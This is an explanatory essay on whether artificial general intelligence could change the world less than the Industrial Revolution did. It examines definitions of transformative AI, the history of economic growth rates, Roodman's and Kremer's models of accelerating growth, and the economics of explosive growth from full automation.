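# Could artificial general intelligence change the world less than the Industrial Revolution did?

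## What the claim says and how it can be read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. People usually compare its possible effects with those of the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the mid-eighteenth century, introduced mechanised manufacturing and factories, and started the economic growth that continues today. Many people who study the risks of AI assume that AGI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A minority of them expect a smaller change, and many economists agree with that minority or think it could be right.

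People who say AGI will change the world less than the Industrial Revolution did can mean different things. They might be talking about world output, the way people live, or the course of history over the next thousand years. Their forecast might cover this century or have no date. It might also be about either the most likely outcome or the average over all outcomes. These can differ so much that someone can think AGI will probably have a smaller effect than the Industrial Revolution, but that its average effect would be larger.

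### Where the yardstick came from

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, did much to popularise the comparison in debates about AI. As the organisation prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". To find causes with very high stakes, Karnofsky suggested asking which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in a given field could compare. The answer was usually no, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could. The comparison therefore began as a way to pick out extreme scenarios worth preparing for, "even if they're unlikely". Karnofsky put the chance of transformative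 AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but did not predict that it would arrive by then.

Because the rough definition left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
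- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The test about jobs does not refer to a transition. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one, but he wrote that neither strictly implies the other. His definitions therefore allow for AI that could do half the world's paid work and still change the world less than the Industrial Revolution did.

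Three years later a colleague, Muehlhauser (2019), reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most readers had taken the definition to mean something much smaller, probably because they had in mind the popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and political freedom across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, either world war, or the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions" that a fourth implies. The misreading matters here because someone who agrees that AI will be "another industrial revolution", but is thinking of electricity or computers, may in Muehlhauser's terms be predicting that AI will change the world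 much less than the Industrial Revolution did.

### Defining AI by ability or by effect

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and test each with methods that psychologists developed for people. They warn that the resulting score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. They also leave out motor skills and touch, whereas a definition based on "most human professions" would seem to include the work of cooks, nurses and builders. AI limited to cognitive work would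 leave a large share of the world's work to people, at least until it helped design machines to do the rest.

Some definitions also depend on economic results. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a threshold of $100 billion in profit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on market effect mix a claim about ability with the economics of deployment, since economic value is not a cognitive property. Such definitions would distort the present question, because if AI counted as AGI only once it had earned a fortune or replaced most workers, a world full of very capable but little-used AI could never count as a case of AGI having a small effect.

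Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI has the same problem in a stronger form. It makes the claim false by definition, because a system that changed the world less than the Industrial Revolution did would not count as transformative AI. The definition already includes the size of the change, so a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is no evidence about how much AGI would change the world.

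AGI is not guaranteed to be transformative. Karnofsky thought it would likely, "though not definitely", be so, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI could match the Industrial Revolution by itself. Transformative AI might also arrive without AGI, for instance if a system with narrow abilities sped up science enough.

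Later writers have used "transformative AI" more loosely, so it pays to check what an author means by it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels:

- *Narrowly transformative* AI changes one domain in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative* AI does the same to most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- *Radically transformative* AI reaches the level of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

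In this vocabulary there is nothing contradictory about transformative AI that matters less than the Industrial Revolution.

Economists have tended to move the definition of transformative AI towards ability. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, then quotes Karnofsky's sentence as though the two definitions were equivalent. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use the term for something like a "country of geniuses in a data center". That phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and describes millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest human minds and work much faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the same three economists have also defined transformative AI by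 its effect, as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by at least three to five times the historical rate. This definition sets a threshold for productivity growth but leaves open how large the total change would be.

Here "transformative AI" keeps Karnofsky's rough meaning, and the claim under examination is about AGI.

### Output, living conditions and the long run

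Output is the easiest effect to compare across centuries, but it can miss a good deal. In a chapter of the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out much of what AI does, including free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. A cheap cure for a common disease might raise life expectancy a lot while adding little to GDP. Output could also rise without most people living better, if the gains went to a few owners or into military competition. Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), a podcast episode with Korinek, raises the question of whether faster growth means better lives or only more output. Muehlhauser's six measures mostly concern living conditions and power, and only one of them is output. A person could reasonably judge that AGI would change some of the six more than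 the Industrial Revolution did, and others less.

The claim can also be read as being about the world's trajectory, meaning its path over time, including lasting features such as who holds power and whether humanity survives. If AGI added only modestly to output but allowed one government to stay in power indefinitely, it could change that trajectory more than the steam engine did. It might instead make everyone rich within a decade but leave the far future much as it would have been anyway.

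The size of a change is also different from anyone's power to steer it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would still be felt today, and doubted that there was much. This doubt about people's influence does not imply a small effect, and Garfinkel thought AI very likely to be one of the most transformative technologies.

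### If AGI arrives, or by a certain date

The conditional reading assumes that AGI exists and concerns how large its effect would be. Agrawal and colleagues took this approach when they told contributors to the volume they commissioned to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the technology exists. Participants in *What's the chance that AI doesn't have that much of an impact*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, instead considered AI's impact by 2100. Someone can answer that the impact will be small only because they doubt AGI will exist by then. That answer reflects when they expect AGI to arrive, and perhaps not what they think it would do.

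The size of the predicted effect also depends on whether it must have happened by a given date or only been "locked in" by then. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that when he speaks of AI having an effect on this scale within a few decades, he means that developments in AI may have more or less locked it in by then, even if most of it is still to come. He compares this to 1810, when the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed although most of the world had yet to feel it. Someone with the same view of the future who counts only the effects realised by the deadline will give a smaller estimate.

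In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find the same confusion in forecasts of AGI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, since they are forecasting different events.

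The speed of a change is also separate from its total size. World output that grows by 3% a year takes about 78 years to rise tenfold. At 30% a year, a common threshold for what economists call explosive growth, it takes about nine. The total increase is the same, but the faster-growing world would have far less time to adapt. Several well-known sceptical positions are mainly about speed. As the commentary *Lab vs. Life* points out, the central thesis of "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that the impact will be gradual. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so its title doesn't imply small effects. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a way to quantify this kind of disagreement. It defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs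 and the date when AI actually does half of them. A long gap would make AGI look unimpressive for years, but it wouldn't determine how much AGI eventually changes the world.

### What "expected" adds

The expected effect of AGI is the average of its possible effects, each weighted by its probability. Suppose someone sets the effect of the Industrial Revolution at 1 and, assuming AGI arrives, holds the following beliefs:

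| Effect of AGI (Industrial Revolution = 1) | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| **Expected effect** | | **1.48** |

This person thinks AGI will probably change the world less than the Industrial Revolution did, and would bet on it at three to two. But the expected effect is about one and a half times as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and two thirds of it comes from an outcome with a one in ten chance. So a person can consistently believe that AGI's effect will probably be smaller and deny that it is smaller in expectation.

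The claim about expectation is much stronger than the other, and anyone making it needs a view about the extreme outcomes in particular. In the example, the smaller outcomes contribute 0.48 to the total. If the probabilities stay the same, the total falls below 1 only if the extreme outcome is less than 5.2 times the Industrial Revolution, instead of ten. If the extreme outcome stays at ten times, its probability has to fall below about 5%, with the rest divided between the smaller outcomes in the same proportions.

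More generally, let *p* be the probability of the extreme outcome, *T* its size, and *m* the average size of everything else, with *m* below 1. The expected effect is *pT* + (1 − *p*)*m*, and this is less than 1 only if

*p* < (1 − *m*) / (*T* − *m*).

If the extreme outcome is a hundred times the size of the Industrial Revolution and the smaller outcomes are the same as in the table, the limit on *p* is a little under half of one per cent. Even if AGI would do nothing in every other case, *p* must be below 1/*T* for the stronger claim to hold. Someone who holds that claim therefore has to think the extreme outcomes are very unlikely, not just unlikely, or have some reason why the effect could not grow that large.

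All of this depends on what is measured and on what scale. Ten times the change in output has a fairly clear meaning, but ten times the change in political freedom is much less clear. If we average the logarithms of the three effects, so that a tenfold increase counts as much as a tenfold decrease, the same beliefs give a typical effect of about 0.61 times that of the Industrial Revolution. The example also counts the size of a change whether it is good or bad, so human extinction would be an enormous effect. Averaging benefits against harms would answer a different question.

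Setting a deadline for AGI's arrival also changes the expected effect. Suppose the person in the example gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date, counts everything it would eventually do, and thinks lesser AI alone would have an effect of 0.2. The expected effect is then half of 1.48 plus half of 0.2, or 0.84. They would now accept "smaller in expectation" for AI by that date, but still reject it for AGI if it arrives.

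The probabilities in such a table can come from an inside view or an outside view. An inside view is based on the details of the particular case, such as which tasks AGI could take over and what would hold back the rest. An outside view is based on how similar cases turned out or on what other informed people think. *My AI Opinions*, for example, leaves some probability for very late dates partly because "some smart people" consider them possible.

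## How large the Industrial Revolution was, and whether it predicts another acceleration

Many people use the history of economic growth as an outside view on AGI. They reason that growth has sped up enormously at least once before, when hardly anyone in 1750 could have predicted it, so perhaps it could do so again. Whether that inference works depends partly on how large the earlier change was, and the change per year was smaller than the name "Industrial Revolution" suggests.

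### Slow by the year

British output per person grew by only about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, a rate at which incomes take roughly a thousand years to double (Clancy 2026, *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*). Growth then rose to about 1.02% a year by 1850 and stayed there until 1913. People cite this roughly fifteenfold increase as the precedent when they say that growth could rise tenfold again.

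By modern standards, though, 1.02% is slow. American output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year for the last 150 years (Halperin 2026, *Macrohistory in Six Facts*). Britain's total output grew faster because its population was also rising, but never at a rate that would be remarkable now. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, gives 2.3% a year for the strongest period, in the mid-1800s. Total output in the United States grew by an average of 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2025.

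The economic historian Joel Mokyr describes a growing, though not universal, consensus that Britain's early industrial growth was slower than scholars had once supposed. He reports in *Editor's Introduction* that some historians would drop the term "Industrial Revolution" because it suggests a change as abrupt as the French Revolution. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, a handbook chapter, instead stresses how sudden the change was. He finds that growth in efficiency, meaning output from a given set of inputs, rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within fifty years of 1800, which he calls the blink of an eye in the long history of humanity. Both descriptions are fair, because fifty years is very short compared with human history but as long as a person's whole working life.

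Many workers waited decades to gain from the Industrial Revolution. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, cites the historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and caught up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. In *The Hinge of Human History* (2023), the economist Brad DeLong recalls that even in 1871, more than 150 years after the steam engine was invented, John Stuart Mill saw no reason to revise his opinion that mechanical inventions had not yet changed human destiny much.

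DeLong dates the real transformation from about 1870. Tyler Cowen, another economist, took up that view in *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) and observed that people "woke up fifty years later to an entirely different world" of electricity, consumer goods and easy travel. Yet Cowen knew of no extreme figures for output or productivity in those years. So if AGI arrives and measured growth stays ordinary for a few decades, that will be weak evidence that its total effect will be small.

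### Vast over two centuries

Small growth rates compound into large changes if they last. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a series in which world output rises from $741 billion in 1820 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, or about a hundredfold. The world's population grew a little over sevenfold in that time, so income per person rose about thirteenfold. Estimates of this rise vary widely. Halperin estimates that people today are about ten times richer than their great-great-great-grandparents, who were only about twice as rich as people in the time of Jesus. DeLong's older figures show a rise of more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. The size of the estimate depends a lot on how it values goods that nobody could buy in 1800.

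Income is only one of the six measures that Muehlhauser charted. His original study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), follows them from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, and all six bend sharply upward soon after 1800:

- Life expectancy at birth varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation, between about 25 and 30. By 2000 the world average was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.
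- Nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty for nearly all of history. The share began to fall substantially only in the industrial era.
- Energy use per person, counting food, fuel and raw materials, crept upward for millennia and then soared. These estimates come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the most developed regions of East and West, so Muehlhauser guesses that a curve for the whole world would bend less.
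- War-making capacity, also from Morris, stands in for technological power in general, on the reasoning that a society able to drop bombs on the far side of the world within hours can also send goods there. Every earlier military advance, chariots and cavalry included, is tiny beside the difference between 1800 and 2000.
- Less than 1% of people lived in democracies in 1800, by the dataset Muehlhauser used. The share then climbed steeply.

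Even the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed nearly 10% of the world's population, did not lastingly change any of the curves. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations*, he points to a fall in income per person between 1000 and 1300 that "probably felt pretty awful" at the time but looks like a flat line on a chart that runs to 2000. He also writes that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, and less elsewhere. If AGI cured every cancer and did nothing else for health, life expectancy would rise by less than a tenth as much as it did after industrialisation.

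This yardstick has two weaknesses. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness, trust or the quality of relationships, so we don't know how much those changed. He also assumed, for convenience, that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of everything that followed, though he called this "quite plausibly wrong". If sanitation, vaccination and democracy would have spread anyway, the Industrial Revolution's own effect was smaller than the charts suggest, and AGI would have less to match.

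Because the change was slow and then cumulative, the comparison depends heavily on the period. The bar is low if AGI's first thirty years are compared with Britain between 1760 and 1790, and very high if they are compared with the whole of the last two centuries. Even when the periods are equal, a fair test has to measure what AGI adds to the growth that would have happened without it. If income per person at the technological frontier keeps growing at 2% a year, it will rise about 52-fold in two hundred years, which is more than any of the estimates above for the last two hundred. The next two centuries could therefore transform incomes more than the last two did without any acceleration. Halperin notes that running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all appear in the American figures as a continuation of the 2% trend.

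Clancy's British figures allow a rough version of that test. At 1.02% a year, incomes rise 7.6-fold in two hundred years. At the old rate of 0.07%, they would have risen by 15%, so the acceleration left people about 6.6 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. To have the same effect over two hundred years, AGI would have to raise growth per person from 2% a year to only about 3%. To do it in fifty years, AGI would have to raise growth to almost 6%. Counting the later rise from 1% to 2% as part of the Industrial Revolution's effect increases the two-century figure to about 4%. All of these rates are far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, so AGI could match the Industrial Revolution's effect on income without reaching that threshold.

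### Growth that feeds on itself

Some researchers draw much bolder conclusions from history because they see the Industrial Revolution as one part of a longer acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known version of this idea in 1993. He argued that larger populations have more ideas, and that everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it. Better ideas about farming produce more food. Before modern times, extra food mostly led to more surviving children rather than a higher standard of living, so the population grew and had still more ideas. If this loop governed history, the population should have grown faster as it got larger. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population.

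Roodman, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, worked with a more general form of the relationship:

*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the population or the economy, *g* is its growth rate, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *B* is 1, which is Kremer's result, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

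The same thing happens more gently for any *B* above zero, and the formula then reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes twenty years and *B* is 1, the next takes ten years, then five, then two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into forty years. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population since the birth of Jesus and announced, evidently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke one link in the loop.

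Growth in total output has slowed less than population growth, and Roodman fitted the formula to output instead. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people each producing $400 a year, roughly enough to survive. He then added chance to the model, using mathematics also used to price financial options, so that a plague or war could set the economy back for centuries and a lucky invention could move it ahead. He estimated *B* at about 0.55, which makes each doubling take about two thirds as long as the previous one. Actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the ten thousand histories he simulated.

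Projected forward from 2019, the fitted model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson wrote in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model implies a 50% probability that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

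Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as boom. He did not believe that output would become infinite. In the technical paper behind the essay, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he reports that the infinities disappear once the model also tracks natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into an implosion. A 2026 version of the paper keeps the median year of 2047. Roodman contrasts it with an inside view he considers reasonable, in which world growth slows to 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poorer countries finish catching up.

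Roodman's model fits worst for the periods with the best data. When Roodman fitted it only to the years up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Repeating the test for 1870 and 1913 also gave results above the 90th percentile, so by this test the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, AI Impacts found the Industrial Revolution "almost perfectly on trend", but only on what the group calls a very crude plot of output against doubling time. Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts.

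This recent error changes the predicted date by about two decades. In the simple formula, which leaves out chance, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. For that to be 28 years in 2019, world output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year. It had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from the actual growth rate would move the date from 2047 to around 2070, and that still assumes that growth starts accelerating again. The model uses only the size of the economy, so it doesn't account for the slowdown in growth.

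### How much the ancient figures can bear

Any claim about ten thousand years of acceleration also relies on estimates for periods long before anyone collected statistics. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The similarity between published series adds little evidence that they are accurate. A data note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), found that several well-known series, including Kremer's, mostly recombine the same six sources. Kremer relied chiefly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky", then added, "Well, not often." Output figures for the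 period before 1800 are no more independent, since they are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before. He found the best-grounded of them at least weakly in tension with the idea that the growth rate had always risen in proportion to the size of the economy. He found reasons to doubt Kremer's theory too. Estimating one of its key parameters from newer data could remove its prediction of ever-faster growth, and he took the history of farming as a sign that the theory gave innovation too large a role. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does, and that people know very little about growth before then.

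This matters for AGI because the two readings of the past imply different futures. If growth has always tended to accelerate, the steady growth of the twentieth century is a pause, and one should expect a further acceleration. History gives no particular reason to expect another acceleration if the world went through a single transition and settled at a new rate.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Garfinkel and accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use. World growth in that period was below 0.1% a year. If the true population in year 1 was one and a half times the usual estimate, annual growth over the next fifteen centuries was almost 0.03 percentage points lower than estimated, which is enough to erase much of the apparent speed-up. But he thought that discarding these data left the case for steady acceleration about as strong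 as before, since they had also supplied some of the evidence against it. The data from 1500 onwards, which everyone considers better, show growth climbing for centuries. A model with only a few constant growth rates fits that climb badly, even though it has more parameters to adjust. Christiano thought people believe in separate revolutions mainly because of the stories historians tell.

Garfinkel accepted some of this. He thought it more likely that growth in each era varied without much pattern below some rough ceiling than that it jumped cleanly from one steady rate to another.

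Regional evidence gives some support to jumps. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates population growth in northern South America over nearly thirteen thousand years. For roughly the first nine thousand, the population grew only about 0.8% a century. Around 3,600 years ago, growth rose to about 11% a century, a thirteenfold increase, with a plausible range of 8 to 22. That is proportionally about as large as Britain's industrial acceleration. However, the model assumes exactly one change of rate, so the result estimates the jump's date and size but doesn't rule out a gradual rise. Christiano also distrusts radiocarbon evidence of population growth for periods when people were changing how they lived, which is when jumps would occur. And if many regions jumped at different times, the world total could still have accelerated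 smoothly.

### Whether separate jumps would be reassuring

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson treated past jumps in growth as a reason to think another might come. He divided the history of world output into successive hunting, farming and industrial growth modes. Within each mode the economy doubled at a fairly regular interval, and each new mode was on the order of a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson suggested that, if another jump were of similar size, a new mode might begin within the next century with an economy that doubles in days or weeks.

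Roodman uses this result in his reply to Garfinkel, in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He points out that once the economy doubles every few weeks, the next jump could follow within days, so the forecast is again explosive growth. He adds that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. Karnofsky argued similarly in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that if better data refuted Roodman's curve, he would still expect a good replacement to show a substantial chance of explosive growth this century.

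Hanson's extrapolation, however, rests on only two transitions between three growth modes, and the evidence is weakest for the earlier one. Two cases cannot show that the jumps have a typical size or spacing, or that there will be a third. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and put "significant weight" on all of those episodes being in the past.

Roodman's last argument is that because his model allows infinite output, giving it even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the expected value of future output infinite. Roodman himself considers infinite output impossible, and any physical limit on the economy makes the expected value finite, though it can still be large. A 1% chance that output grows a thousandfold contributes ten times today's output to the average, which is more than the economy would produce after a century of steady 2% growth.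 But the 1% needs justification. However well the model fits the previous ten thousand years, it has overestimated growth since 1990, which is a reason not to put much trust in its forecast for the next thirty years.

### What an equally surprising jump would look like now

A simpler argument from history doesn't rely on ancient data. Anyone in the early 1700s who heard that growth would rise more than tenfold would have found it absurd, and would have been wrong. People today therefore should not dismiss growth of 20% or 30% a year merely because it sounds absurd. Clancy thinks this argument overstates the precedent, for two reasons.

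His first point is that single years with growth ten times the long-run average were fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution. Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, which a good harvest could easily deliver, so an English farmer of 1700 had lived through many years of growth at the pace industrial Britain would later sustain. Long-run growth then rose because bad years stopped cancelling out the good ones. Years at ten times the average are much rarer today. They would require growth of about 20%, which no frontier economy normally reaches, so people in rich countries have no experience of explosive growth.

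Clancy then compares the British acceleration with the normal variation in growth at the time, dividing the rise in average growth by the standard deviation of yearly growth, which is the typical distance of a single year from the average. Multiplying the result by today's standard deviation gives an acceleration of equivalent size. By this method, a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would bring growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year.

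The answer depends on the unit used to measure the Industrial Revolution's acceleration. The following comparison applies each measure to growth of 2% a year.

| How one measures the earlier acceleration | Its size | Growth after a step of the same size today |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of growth rates, 0.07% to 1.02% | about 15 times | about 29% |
| Ratio of growth rates, 0.01% to 1% | 100 times | about 200% |
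| Percentage points added, 0.07% to 1.02% | 0.95 points | about 3% |
| Standard deviations of yearly growth | Clancy's estimate | about 2.8% |

The second row uses Halperin's rounded figures for growth before 1750 and after 1870. Nobody can measure medieval growth well enough to tell 0.07% from 0.01%, but the first figure gives a forecast of 29% and the second gives 200%. If the true figure were zero, the ratio of later growth to earlier growth would be infinite. This sensitivity is a serious defect in the tenfold argument, and Clancy is right to look for something better.

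Standard deviations have their own defect, which is that they depend on how much growth usually varies from year to year. Growth before 1750 varied largely because of weather, war and disease, and today it varies with recessions, which governments and central banks try to soften. If they halved those swings, Clancy's method would predict an acceleration half as large, although nothing about AI would have changed. Similarly, steadier harvests in the 1600s would have made the Industrial Revolution count as a bigger event. Standard deviations measure how much a change would stand out to people used to ordinary years. They are the right unit for Clancy's purpose, because he is answering an argument about incredulity, but they are a poor measure of how powerful a technology is.

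One could also object that a lasting change in average growth should be compared with the variation of long-run averages, not with the variation of single years. Fifty-year averages vary much less than single years, but this is true both before 1750 and today. Using long-run averages would therefore raise Clancy's figure only if they vary more today, relative to single years, than they did before 1750. American growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, so the change could just as well lower the figure.

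So the 2.8% is best read as a limit on what the precedent can show, not a forecast. Other sceptics of explosive growth reason from the economics of AI itself and arrive at higher numbers. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, but call 4–5% a reasonable baseline.

Even these modest rates would add up over a long period. If growth per person rose from 2% to 2.8% and stayed there for two centuries, people would end up nearly five times as rich as they would otherwise have been, compared with 6.6 times for Britain's acceleration. At 4.5%, the gain would match Britain's in under eighty years. A forecaster can therefore reject explosive growth and still expect AGI to raise incomes about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, provided the higher rate lasts.

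Whether another acceleration would last depends on its cause, which can't be determined from growth rates alone. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, expects AI to change economies broadly but gradually at first, as electricity and the computer did. If it eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, he thinks the closest parallels will be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post, also bases its comparison on the mechanism behind growth. It treats the two centuries before 1800 and the computer age from 1970 to 2022 as similar slow periods before something new replaces a scarce input. The post allows that AI could replace labour in most tasks and still be too expensive to raise growth much, but calls this very unlikely. Kremer's loop, in which more people produced more ideas and those ideas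 supported more people, stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that did research, and whose output paid for more AI, could restart the loop with machines in place of people.

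## Why full automation could exceed the Industrial Revolution

The theoretical case for a change larger than the Industrial Revolution rests on two feedback loops. In the first, people invest output in machines that do human work, and those machines produce more output. In the second, some of the machines do research that makes the others more productive. The first loop alone could multiply the growth rate if the machines were cheap enough. Whether growth would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research.

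Both feedback loops are strongest if machines can do nearly all work, including physical work. AGI as defined here covers only intellectual work, so the full argument applies only once AGI can also run affordable robots.

### Labour that savings can buy

An economy can save part of its output to buy more factories, vehicles and computers, but not more people. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review written largely at the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that labour is unique because it is the most important input to production and reinvesting output does not increase it.

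Adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns. Economists often describe production with a formula such as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

where *Y* is output, *L* the number of workers, *K* the stock of capital and *A* the level of technology. Doubling workers and capital together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%.

Suppose a country saves 25% of its output each year, its capital is worth three years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Savings add 8.3% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3.3%. Output grows by only about 1%, because the number of workers has not changed. Capital therefore rises relative to output until it is worth five years of output, at which point savings only replace what wears out. Growth then stops unless the population grows or technology improves.

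If machines can do all the work, labour becomes another thing that savings can buy. Doubling the machines doubles output, so capital no longer rises relative to output as the economy expands. Growth can then continue indefinitely at a rate of

growth = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation

With the same figures as before, growth is 3.3% a year. If capital were worth only one year of output, growth would be 20%. Growth of 30% would require capital worth about 0.7 years of output, so that each dollar of capital produced about $1.40 of output a year.

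Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce. If the ratio of the machines' cost to the value of their output were 3, an economy that needed no workers would grow at roughly 3% a year, the world economy's average since 1900.

### What a machine worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a dollar of AI hardware at 2023 prices performs about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, while a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10^22. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the hardware to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. They combine this with American data on output, capital and employment, and find that economic growth would exceed 30% a year if people saved at least 20% of output, as Western countries have done in the past.

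Their equations also give the capital-output ratio for other prices. The growth rates below assume 25% saving, 5% depreciation and no improvement in technology.

| Cost of a machine that replaces one worker | Capital-output ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 33% |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 11% |
| $87,000 | 2.3 | 6% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 2.5% |

If the population stayed the same size, growth of almost 6% a year for fifty years would match the Industrial Revolution's effect on British incomes. Machine workers could therefore cost more than five times what Erdil and Besiroglu estimate and still raise incomes that much within a working lifetime.

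The estimate of $15,000 is very uncertain. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. The $15,000 also leaves out robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000, and if every machine worker needed one, growth would be about 4%. But many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper.

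Depreciation matters too, because computer chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If the machine workers lost 30% of their value each year and other capital lost 5%, growth in the first row would fall from 33% to about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a 40% saving rate, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth even if all capital depreciated at 30% a year.

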